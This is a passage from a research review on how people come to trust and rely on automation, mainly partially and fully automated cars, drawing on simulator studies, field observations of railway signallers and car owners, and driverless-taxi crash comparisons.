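### A test that a higher trust score cannot pass

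Suppose an automated car can handle 900 of 1,000 situations and would fail in the other 100. Relying on the car here means letting it drive without watching closely enough to correct a mistake. With the original car, drivers cannot tell the two kinds of situation apart, so they rely on it in 60% of each. One new display raises trust in every situation, and drivers then rely on the car in 90% of each kind. Another display shows when the car is likely to fail, and drivers then rely on the car in 85% of the situations it can handle and 15% of those it cannot.

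| | Original car | Display that raises trust everywhere | Display that shows likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car capable, driver relies on it | 540 | 810 | 765 |
| Car capable, driver does not rely on it (disuse) | 360 | 90 | 135 |
| Car not capable, driver relies on it (misuse) | 60 | 90 | 15 |
| Car not capable, driver does not rely on it | 40 | 10 | 85 |

The display that raises trust everywhere would probably get the highest trust scores, and it cuts disuse from 360 situations to 90. But it also raises misuse from 60 to 90. Drivers are better off without this display if one case of misuse does more than nine times as much harm as one case of disuse. The difference in harm could easily be that large, since misuse can end in a crash, while disuse often means only some extra effort for the driver.

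A simple score for a design is how often drivers rely on the car when it can handle the situation, minus how often they rely on it when it cannot, both as percentages. The score is zero for the original car and for the display that raises trust everywhere, and 70 percentage points for the display that shows likely failures. Researchers can calculate it only if their experiment includes both kinds of situation. They cannot observe misuse if the automation never fails, and they learn little about disuse if it fails in nearly every event.

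### Displays of uncertainty

A car could show its driver how likely it is to cope with current conditions. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency* (2019), describe two driving experiments from 2013 that tested this. In one, Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 people ride in a simulated automated car through snow. Some saw seven bars in the instrument cluster that indicated how uncertain the system was. They looked away from the road for longer than drivers without the bars, but took over faster when they had to. They also reported less trust in the car.

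Usually, people who trust a car less watch it more. The drivers in the snow may have done the opposite because they relied partly on the display's bars instead of watching the car themselves. If so, their safety depended on whether the bars changed before the car got into trouble.

In the other experiment, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath displayed a simple drawing of an uncertain face whenever the situation was unclear. Drivers who saw it kept a larger margin before a collision and trusted the car more. Drivers took over better in both experiments, even though average trust fell in one and rose in the other.

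Kunze and colleagues tested 34 drivers with a display that changed more gradually. Their simulated Level 3 car drove along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes, while changing fog varied the visibility between about 90 metres and more than a kilometre. They chose fog because water droplets scatter the laser pulses that some automated cars use to sense their surroundings. One group saw an animated heartbeat, which ran at 50 beats a minute in clear air and 140 in thick fog. All the drivers worked on a visual search task on a tablet. Near the end, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane in thick fog, and a takeover request sounded seven seconds before the car would have hit it.

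During the drive, an experimenter repeatedly asked the drivers how much, as a percentage, they trusted the system to drive safely. Trust varied with the fog only among drivers who had the heartbeat. When thick fog came down before the takeover, the share of time these drivers spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, and the share they spent looking at the tablet fell by 22 points. The other drivers did not significantly change where they looked, although the fog was just as visible to them.

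| | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision during the takeover | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if its course and speed stayed the same. Drivers with the heartbeat display had over a second more time to collision and swerved less sharply than drivers without it. The difference in their first reaction could be due to chance, so the display probably helped them mainly by making them aware of the traffic before the request. They also gave better answers when the researchers froze the simulation and asked what was around the car, which fits this explanation.

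The heartbeat comes much closer to passing the test than a general rise in trust does, because drivers relied on the car less in the conditions where it failed and kept trusting it in clear air. But drivers with the heartbeat reported more effort and disliked having to keep checking it. Shortly before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their looking time on the display. They solved fewer search tasks than the other group even in clear air, when the car needed no help, so they lost some of the benefit of automation.

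The experiment also tested the display under conditions that favored it. The researchers tied the heartbeat to the fog, and the only failure came when the heartbeat was fastest. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty, and it may misidentify an obstacle while its software indicates high confidence. A driver who had learned to look up only when the heartbeat quickened might then respond later than a driver with no display. To test this, researchers would have to stage a failure while the heartbeat was slow.

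### Explaining what the car does and why

A spoken message can tell drivers what the problem is, which an uncertainty display does not do. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a pedestrian stepping into the road. About a second before the car braked, one group heard what it was about to do ("Car is braking"), a second heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). The remaining students heard no message.

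Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both what it was doing and why did so 1.06 times. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, so they become passive about steering too, which the car left to them. Students rated the car more highly on a scale made up of "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" when the messages included the reason.

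Students who heard both parts of the message drove most safely but, according to Koo and colleagues, gave the most negative answers to questions about anxiety, annoyance and frustration, perhaps because they had to take in two things at once. The published figures leave some doubt about this. These students averaged 15.57, compared with 11.75 when the message left out the car's action, but the article describes higher scores as more positive. Either the scores or the description must be the wrong way round.

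The evidence for safety is also weak. Koo and colleagues compared six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding, and found a difference in only one. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold 26% of the time. The students also never met a hazard that the automation was designed to miss, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help drivers recognize when the car will fail.

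*Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, reports similar reactions to advance alerts. It covers two simulator experiments with voice alerts and two experiments on public roads with a visual display. Advance alerts eased drivers' anxiety and increased their alertness, sense of control and trust, but too much information overwhelmed them. The greater alertness is encouraging, but the greater trust could mean either that drivers judged the cars more accurately or that they trusted them more regardless of how well the cars drove.

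### Cars that adapt to the driver's trust

If too much information overwhelms drivers and too little leaves them misjudging the car, a car might vary the amount to suit the driver. It would first need to estimate the driver's trust. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and colleagues developed a method for a simulated reconnaissance mission in which an automated aid makes recommendations. Their model treats trust and workload as hidden states, inferring trust from whether people accept recommendations and workload from how long they take to respond.

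The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way of choosing actions when the relevant state is hidden. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the system starts with a 60% probability that a person's trust is high. People with high trust accept 90% of recommendations, and people with low trust accept 50%. If this person rejects one, the probability that their trust is high becomes:

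(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 23%

The system then estimates how each available display would change the person's trust and workload, and selects the one with the best expected outcome. It might show more of the evidence behind a sound recommendation to someone who seems to distrust it, or less detail to someone whose slow answers suggest overload. After the person's next response, the system updates the probabilities and selects a display again.

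Akash and colleagues assume that trust causes people to accept recommendations. But someone may reject a recommendation because they have noticed a mistake in it, and the model would then classify good judgement as low trust. An adaptive display designed to raise this person's trust in response would encourage misuse.

In another 2020 paper, Akash, Jain and Misu applied the approach to Level 2 driving and added drivers' gaze to the evidence. The same year, Hebert Azevedo-Sa and colleagues used a simulated car that compared a driver's estimated trust with its own capability. It encouraged drivers who trusted it too little and warned those who trusted it too much, which shortened the periods of mismatched trust by about 40% on average. The result is promising because trust moved in whichever direction was needed, but a better match between estimated trust and capability doesn't by itself show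 that drivers take over more safely.

More recent research has focused on predicting what individual drivers will do. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people ride through a simulated city in a Level 3 car. Once the automation became available, participants could switch it on and off as they liked. The route included roadworks that forced the car into another lane. At some junctions, participants rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100, which the researchers rescaled to 0–1.

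The model updates trust once a second:

*T*(*k* + 1) = *aT*(*k*) + *bd*(*k*) + *c*

*T*(*k*) is trust at second *k*, and *d*(*k*) is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere. The constant *a* determines how much trust carries over from one second to the next, *b* is the effect of roadworks and *c* is a steady upward or downward push. Perceived risk *R* and workload *W* follow equations of the same form with their own constants. The model predicts that the automation will be on if at least one of these conditions is true:

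*T* > *θ*₁ or *R* < *θ*₂ or *W* > *θ*₃

Each driver has their own thresholds (*θ*₁, *θ*₂ and *θ*₃) and constants, which makes 12 numbers per driver. For example, if *a* is 0.98, *b* is −0.004 and *c* is 0.014, trust settles at 0.70 on ordinary roads and falls towards 0.50 in roadworks. A driver with a trust threshold of 0.60 would switch the automation off after about 35 seconds of roadworks, unless one of the other conditions kept it on.

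Under this rule, a driver may use automation with very little trust in it, as long as the risk seems low or the workload is high. This contradicts Wolf's claim that use requires trust, but Jeevanandam and Jain assumed the rule in their model rather than discovering it. The fitted thresholds are more informative. Trust crossed its threshold during the simulated drive for nine of the 16 participants, perceived risk did so for five, and workload for one. For three participants, only changes in perceived risk accounted for the predicted switching.

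For 13 of the 16 participants, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the time whether the automation was on. High accuracy is easier to achieve here because drivers tend to leave the automation in one state for long stretches. For three participants, no threshold was crossed, so the model predicted no change throughout. It was right 100% of the time for two of them and 90% of the time for the third.

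In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of a drive and used it to predict the second half. They did this for the seven people whose behaviour the model had described best. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them, including one whose three takeovers it predicted correctly. For two others it was 41% and 36%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, dealt with this uncertainty by estimating a range for each state instead of a single value. One of their drivers tended to use the automation when trust was above 0.65 and perceived risk was below 0.30. Suppose the equations give a range of 0.55 to 0.75 for this driver's trust. If the driver leaves the automation on, the system can narrow that range to between 0.65 and 0.75. In practice the ranges have to allow for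 error, so they narrow less than in this example. If an observation falls outside the range, the system refits the model at the driver's next rating.

The 2026 experiment used the same kind of drive with 20 people, and the researchers analysed data from 15 of them. They used a model to predict whether each driver would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later. The model's score is how often it gave a higher probability of use to a moment when the automation was on than to a moment when it was off. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

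| Prediction made | Equations alone | Conventional probabilistic estimate | Estimated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds ahead | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 30 seconds ahead | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 45 seconds ahead | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 60 seconds ahead | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The ranges did best on average at every interval, though scores varied so much between drivers that the small advantage at 15 seconds means little. If a car approaching roadworks that it may not be able to handle could predict a minute ahead that its driver is very unlikely to switch the automation off unprompted, it could issue the takeover request earlier.

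Neither experiment tested such a response, because the cars did not adapt to their drivers. Jeevanandam and Jain leave that step to future work. The automation also handled the whole route without error, although participants did not know that it would. Among the people the 2025 model described well, trust tended to fall in roadworks even though the car was as capable there as elsewhere. By the test for a good design, a driver who switched the automation off in roadworks was disusing it, but such caution was reasonable given what the drivers knew. Predicting that caution accurately is not enough to decide whether the car should encourage it.

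### Drivers who see the danger and do not act

Displays and warnings mostly try to get drivers to look at the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that looking may not be enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation while following another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, and the drivers had to avoid a stationary car or a garbage bag that it had hidden.

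Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues also tested explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. With a sample this size, the true share could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. These drivers saw the object but seem not to have understood that they had to act. Some may also have felt safe because they were on a test track, or thought a garbage bag was not worth avoiding. The 28% therefore does not apply directly to public roads, but even a much smaller share would be a serious problem for a car that depends on its driver.

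The result shows a gap in driver monitoring. An eye-tracking camera and a sensor that detects hands on the wheel would both have classed these drivers as attentive. Such monitoring can still catch a driver who is reading messages and has no chance of seeing the danger, but it cannot detect one who is watching the danger approach and waiting for the car to brake.

Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not depend on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to take an active part. A carmaker could make this clear by leaving some of the steering to the driver, so that the car drifts if the driver does nothing. Such a system would do less of the driving, but drivers would find out that they had to take part within seconds instead of at the first obstacle.

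Training is difficult for a similar reason, because half an hour of faultless driving can weaken the effect of a warning about limits. Beggiato's drivers tended to forget problems they had read about but never encountered. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from outside driving. In that study, 418 people in the UK judged 15 computer assessments of skin lesions after one of five introductions, most of which included examples of confident or unconfident assessments. One introduction also showed that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the result.

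Only the introduction that disclosed this weakness reliably affected how closely participants' trust matched the system's accuracy, and only when they rated individual cases. Their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The cases they happened to see mattered much more than the introduction they received. Similarly, what a car does on its owner's first few drives may matter more than a sentence in its manual.

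This is a reason to let drivers safely experience a system's limits before they rely on it, as the Ulm researchers did by combining an explanation with practice. Practice alone may not be enough, because Nkusi and colleagues reported alarming responses to unannounced failures.

### Cars that converse with their drivers

Language models allow a car to discuss a situation with its driver instead of showing a fixed symbol or playing a recorded message. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, considers how this could affect trust in conditional automation. The paper analyzes earlier research and proposes new research, but reports no experiment.

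Feng imagines a driver who is watching a film as the car nears roadworks. The car asks the driver to stop the film and check the road, and the driver looks up briefly and says, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation or may only be complying with the request. The reply could equally mean that the driver is confident in the car or ready to take over. A prompted glance is also weaker evidence of attention than an unprompted one, so a model fitted to ordinary driving may misjudge drivers who are talking with the car.

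Feng also suggests that a driver's trust in one of the car's abilities could spread to another. A driver might get excellent advice about routes and restaurants from the car's voice assistant for several months, and then supervise the car less as it drives through roadworks, even though good advice is very little evidence of good steering. Feng presents this as a possibility to investigate.

Existing evidence is mixed on whether good advice from a car makes people trust its driving. In the simulated dairy, distrust spread only between functions of the same component, but drivers may come to treat navigation and steering as one component if both use the same voice. A name and a voice also raised trust in the car called Iris. But neither experiment varied the quality of a car's advice, so neither shows that good advice has this effect.

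Feng proposes varying the quality of the car's advice and driving separately. Each driver would have a car with one of the four combinations of good or bad advice and good or poor driving, and all the cars would converse in the same style. If trust spreads from the advice to the driving, drivers who receive good advice will supervise a car that drives poorly less closely than those who receive bad advice. Researchers would need to record when people hand over control and how closely they watch, since they could not tell from favourable ratings alone whether people had relied on the car too much.

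If a car apologizes fluently after a driving error, its driver might also regain confidence before anyone has corrected the fault. After a software update, the driver may instead trust the car too little. The car may be more capable, but the driver's expectations and the car's stored record of the driver's habits are still based on the old version.

The results so far concern conversation more than driving. Feng cites a 2026 test-track study by Lewis Cockram and colleagues in which talking with a language model changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared. It is still unclear whether they took over from the car any better. In a 2024 study by Stampf and colleagues, passengers negotiated with an automated vehicle that would not speed. Some rated the exchange favourably while trying to get around the restriction, so people can enjoy talking to a car without accepting its limits.

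Conversation also takes time. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 133 metres during a four-second question and answer, and farther if there is a follow-up question. Feng therefore argues that designers should plan the conversation and the driving together, so that the car always has a safe manoeuvre left if the driver answers unclearly or not at all. Researchers would also have to compare each message with silence, because a driver who is already looking at the roadworks may do better without being asked about them.

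## Observation of systems in daily use

Participants in driving experiments could seldom choose freely whether to use the automation. People can often override a system or leave it off at work and in their own cars, so observing them there is a better way to find out whether those who distrust automation avoid it.

### Railway signallers

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 experienced British railway signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes. The signallers supervised Automated Route Setting, software that uses the timetable to set a route for each train and decides which train goes first when some are late. They could switch the software off, block it on part of the track or set a route themselves before it did.

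Every five seconds, an observer recorded what the signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring their screens, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to the task, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Afterwards, they rated their agreement with 19 statements about the software, including one that they trusted it.

Signallers who intervened less reported more trust and a better understanding of how the software worked and why it made its decisions. But the ratings did not differ significantly between those who monitored most and those who monitored least. In the pooled eye-tracking experiments, by contrast, people with more trust looked less often at the automated task. Professional habit may explain the difference, since no signaller left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

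Balfe and colleagues compared two very small groups, eight signallers who intervened relatively little and five who intervened a lot. They tested all 19 statements against three activities, making 57 comparisons. Nine passed the usual 5% threshold, when about three would be expected to pass by chance alone. But people's answers to such statements tend to be correlated, so one or two unusual signallers could have produced several of the nine. None of the nine would pass a threshold strict enough to allow for 57 comparisons. A single session may also be a poor guide to how someone usually works. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

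Even if the link is real, its cause is unclear. Signallers who don't understand the software may step in because they find it hard to predict what it will do next. But signallers who always step in early see less of what the software would have done, so they learn less about it. Someone who likes to be in control might both intervene more and rate the software lower.

The study also provides a more direct test of whether people use automation only if they trust it. Three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted the software, yet only one chose to work without it. At least two therefore used a system they said they did not trust. Most signallers considered it less competent than themselves, but they let it handle routine traffic and overruled it when they disagreed. They could do this because they did not have to choose between accepting all its decisions and setting every route by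 hand.

Balfe and colleagues count interventions as disuse. That is right only if leaving the software alone would have produced a better result, which they did not measure. The signallers thought the software performed well in normal running but badly during disruption, so some of their interventions may have prevented delays.

### Features that car owners leave on

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organization, checks which driver-assistance features are on when owners bring their cars to dealers for service, so it doesn't have to rely on what owners say they do. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes an early count in which only a third of the cars had lane-departure warning on, while all but one had forward-collision warning on.

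Lane warnings sound much more often in ordinary driving, partly because many drivers change lanes without signalling. In The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017), owners who had switched the warnings off typically called them distracting and unnecessary. These drivers may have believed that the car was crossing the line each time a warning sounded, but they didn't need the warning.

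The newest count is in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024). Observers checked 2,384 cars from model years 2017 to 2023 in the Washington, DC, area between August and October 2023. All the cars had lane-departure warning, and 99% also had lane-departure prevention, which steers or brakes lightly to keep the car in its lane. At least one of the two systems was on in 87%, compared with 51% in a similar count in 2016. Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of the cars in which observers could make the comparison.

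| Maker | Cars observed | Lane warning or prevention on | Prevention on, where fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | 97% |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | 89% |
| Ford | 325 | 78% | 35% |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | 56% |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | 58% |
| Kia | 41 | 56% | 46% |

Mazda and Volvo, which made 60% of the cars, contribute heavily to the total of 87%. The average is 77% when each maker has equal weight. Use of lane prevention rose in Ford, Honda and Volvo cars between the two counts, so the mix of cars does not explain the whole increase.

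Much of the variation seems to come from design. Hyundai and Kia, which had the lowest rates, mainly warned drivers with sounds, while Ford, Honda and Volvo mainly used steering wheel vibration. After allowing for differences between makers, Cox and colleagues found that a lane system was 15% more likely to be on if drivers had to turn it off through a settings menu rather than with a button, even though the type of control does not make a system more trustworthy.

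A system's performance also affects whether drivers keep it on. Cars with lane departure prevention were 54% more likely to have their system on than cars with warnings alone. Cox and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which drivers made more use of the prevention systems that intervened earlier and stopped more drifts. Better performance may have led drivers to keep the systems on by raising their trust, but it may also have done so by making the systems less irritating.

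A feature can be on even if the driver never decided to use it. In an earlier IIHS survey, people who had bought their cars new reported more trust in such systems than people who had bought used ones. Yet in the 2023 count, lane systems were on in 89% of used cars and 87% of cars still with their first owner. Some second owners may have kept the previous owner's setting.

The figure for emergency braking is even weaker evidence of what drivers choose. Observers could include only 293 cars, because most newer models from these makers either don't let drivers switch it off or switch it back on at the next start. Ford, however, let owners of its F-150 pickup switch it off because they may fit equipment such as a snowplough to the front bumper. It was off in 14% of the 96 F-150s. Some Hyundais and Kias let drivers choose a warning without braking, but few of these cars were set that way. In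 December 2026, IIHS announced that carmakers had met the last goal, covering heavier vehicles, of a voluntary pledge to fit emergency braking. Carmakers have thus spread the technology mostly by making it standard, regardless of drivers' opinions of it.

### Speed warnings: distrust, annoyance and disagreement

Intelligent speed assistance uses maps, cameras or both to determine the speed limit, and warns drivers who exceed it. Some versions also limit the car's speed. Drivers might switch it off for different reasons. One might no longer believe it after seeing it take the limit from a sign on a side road. Another might accept that it is right but be unable to stand the beep. A third might want to drive at 75 mph where the limit is 70.

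Better maps might win back drivers who distrust the system, and a gentler alert might satisfy those who find it annoying, but neither would help with drivers who want to speed. These drivers would be no keener to use the system if they were more confident that it reads signs correctly. Under Lee and See's definition, they could also be said to lack trust, because the system does not serve their goals.

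The 2023 count helps separate annoyance from distrust. Visual speed warnings were on in 70% of the 1,214 cars that had them, but audible ones were on in only 14% of the 763 cars that had them. Both warnings use the same information about the speed limit, so doubts about accuracy are unlikely to explain most of the gap. They may explain some of it, since a mistaken beep is harder to ignore than a mistaken icon.

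Factory settings probably matter as well. The default setting in the 2017 manual for one Mazda model shows the limit with the warning off, and 77% of the Mazdas were set that way. Only 2% of Mazdas had the sound on, compared with 15% of Volvos and 16 of the 19 Hyundais and Kias.

In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, many drivers disagreed with the system's aim. About 80% said they would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. Although the earlier alert is no less accurate, many drivers don't think such a small excess is worth a warning.

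More than 60% of drivers in the same survey were open to keeping an audible alert on, but the alert was on in only 14% of cars. Similar caution applies to the self-reports in IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, in which 87% of nearly 3,500 owners said they kept their attention monitor on for most or all drives.

European evidence on speed assistance goes back to large Swedish trials between 1999 and 2002, which Cox and colleagues cite as showing that audible warnings reduce speeding. Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten reported in 2012 on British field trials in which people drove for several months with a system that held the car to the speed limit unless they overrode it. The drivers sped less, but they tended to override the system on the roads where it was most needed, and those who stood to benefit most overrode it most. Distrust is a poor explanation for this, because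 a speed limiter is as accurate for people who like to drive fast as it is for other drivers.

Those trials predate the European Union's rule that new cars must have speed assistance. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. This could raise use considerably without changing drivers' trust in the system. The rule also lets a car show a visual alert first and sound one only if the driver does not slow down, which might reduce annoyance. In the United States, where the technology is voluntary, Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that two-thirds of the 2025 models IIHS had tested could at least show the driver the speed limit.

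### Partial automation over several weeks

Lane warnings and emergency braking act only when something goes wrong. Partial automation works continuously, and the driver has to decide when to switch it on and how closely to watch it.

In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for about a month to see how drivers' disengagement changes with experience. Ten drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo that could also keep itself centred in the lane. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the combined system as at the beginning. These signs included taking both hands off the wheel and using a phone.

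Growing trust would explain this, and so would getting used to being filmed. With ten drivers per car, the size of the change is also uncertain. Still, its direction is worrying, because a test drive or an hour in a simulator would not reveal the change.

Reminders to pay attention help only partly. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* notes that drivers in two recent studies did not always pay attention despite them. In 2024, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues described one month-long trial in which 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 warnings. As the weeks passed, fewer warnings escalated because drivers responded sooner. But around the time of the warnings, they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They seem to have learned to respond to the warnings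 without learning to supervise the car.

Interviews show that people may also use partial automation without trusting it much. Sina Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished Tesla system that extended automation from motorways to city streets. With Autopilot, drivers became complacent over time. Some let their minds wander or fell asleep, and some hung weights on the wheel so that the car would register a hand. With Full Self-Driving Beta, however, drivers had to be ready for the system to do something dangerous at any moment. They found this stressful and tiring but kept using it.

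Curiosity about how the system would behave may have been one reason, as Lee and See suggested for operators in general. The interviews show that some drivers respond to low trust by watching a system closely instead of switching it off. They cannot establish how common this is, because people who try unfinished software and volunteer to talk about it are unlikely to be typical drivers. Tesla has also changed the software many times since the interviews.

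A system's design may influence how attentive drivers are. Some cars allow shared steering, which means drivers can adjust the steering slightly without switching the automation off. In an IIHS survey, owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These answers were self-reported, and cautious drivers may have chosen those cars to begin with. Most drivers surveyed believed their own system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did.

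### When leaving a system off costs safety

A driver who switches off a feature loses safety only if the feature prevents crashes. The evidence that a feature does so is strongest for automatic emergency braking. Cox and colleagues cite five studies, published between 2015 and 2022, that consistently found it reduced front-to-rear crashes, by up to half. Lane-departure warnings are estimated to reduce relevant crashes by only 3% to 11%, and lane-departure prevention by slightly more.

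The estimates for lane warnings probably understate the benefit to people who keep them on, because researchers usually know whether a car has the feature but not whether the driver has switched it off. If half the drivers leave it on and crashes fall by 5% across all the cars that have it, the reduction for those who use it would be about 10%, provided the two groups are otherwise alike. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* also suggests that the early systems may have had less effect because drivers switched them off. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* adds that insurance data had shown no direct benefit from lane warnings, although such data do not record the type of crash.

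The harm from leaving a system off depends heavily on how many crashes the system would prevent. In an invented example, a group of cars without any assistance would have 1,000 front-to-rear crashes and 200 lane-departure crashes a year. If emergency braking prevents half of the front-to-rear crashes, leaving it off in 7% of the cars causes 35 avoidable crashes. If a lane system prevents 10% of the lane-departure crashes, leaving it off in 13% of the cars causes about three. Counting crashes understates the loss from leaving the lane system off, because lane-departure crashes are often deadly, but the gap is still large.

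The evidence for partial automation is much weaker. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined the crash records of Nissan and BMW vehicles and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that other safety features already prevented. A small benefit, or a small harm from inattention, would be hard to detect. If 5% of a driver's crashes would happen where the system is in use, and the system prevents half of them, the driver's total falls by only 2.5%.

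Drivers who leave lane centring off normally still have emergency braking. On present evidence, they give up some comfort on long journeys but no demonstrated safety benefit. This can count as disuse if they would have enjoyed the added comfort, but carmakers have little safety reason to raise these drivers' trust in lane centring. The case for persuading drivers to keep emergency braking on is much stronger, but carmakers have mostly made that persuasion unnecessary.

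### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Many people now choose to ride in driverless taxis. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. This was a state record and 50% more than a year earlier. Compton adds that tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began opening rides there.

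The regulator does not count individual riders, but many of these passengers must have ridden before. Waymo completed about 8.3 million rides in California between April and September. If each ride had carried a different adult, more than a quarter of the state's roughly 31 million adults would have ridden. Yet in the USC survey from earlier in the year, only 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless taxi in the previous 12 months. Tourists can hardly account for the difference. However, the ride totals do not show how many people rode only once.

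Use also depends on what the service offers. Weekly rides fell from about 315,000 in June to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with a change in service: Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months and then gradually returned them from the end of July. Some passengers may have worried about the reason for the pause, but others probably found the trips too slow.

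People who avoid these taxis lose safety only if the cars have a better crash record than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the two in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS conducted independently of Waymo. During the years they studied, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents involving highly automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They considered only 22% serious enough to report, including borderline cases.

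Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle at a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

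Waymo's own researchers have made larger comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), the same journal has since accepted, after peer review, two more Waymo studies on the effects of time and place. One appears to be *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, which covers 127 million miles up to September 2025.

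Human drivers crash most often between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night and in dense areas than people do. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that human drivers with the same pattern of trips would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times the human average. Adjusting for this makes the comparison more favourable to Waymo. For example, if Waymo's crash rate is 70% below the ordinary human average, it is 80% below an adjusted average that is 1.5 times as high.

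| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to December 2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to December 2024 | Non-fatal injury | 81% lower |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Any injury | 82% lower |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower |
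| Waymo | 221 million, to March 2026 | Serious injury or worse | 94% lower |

The comparisons overlap, and all of them depend on Waymo's published mileage. Even so, researchers using different methods have reached similar conclusions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that also found substantial reductions. It also describes a 2024 study that matched 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers and found the automated vehicles less accident-prone in most situations. The results cannot be extended to companies that do not publish their mileage.

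Some of the difference in injuries arises because Waymo cars are often empty. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody on board. The sample was also too small to show much about deaths. At the human rate, about one fatal crash would have been expected in 50 million miles, so the lack of any could easily be luck. CleanTechnica also argues that a fair comparison would use newer human-driven cars with good driver assistance instead of the average car.

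The average crash rate is also a poor standard for an individual because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A careful driver with a third of the average rate would have about 1.35 crashes per million miles, almost the same as Waymo's 1.28. That driver would be only slightly safer in a driverless taxi, while someone who has been drinking might be much safer.

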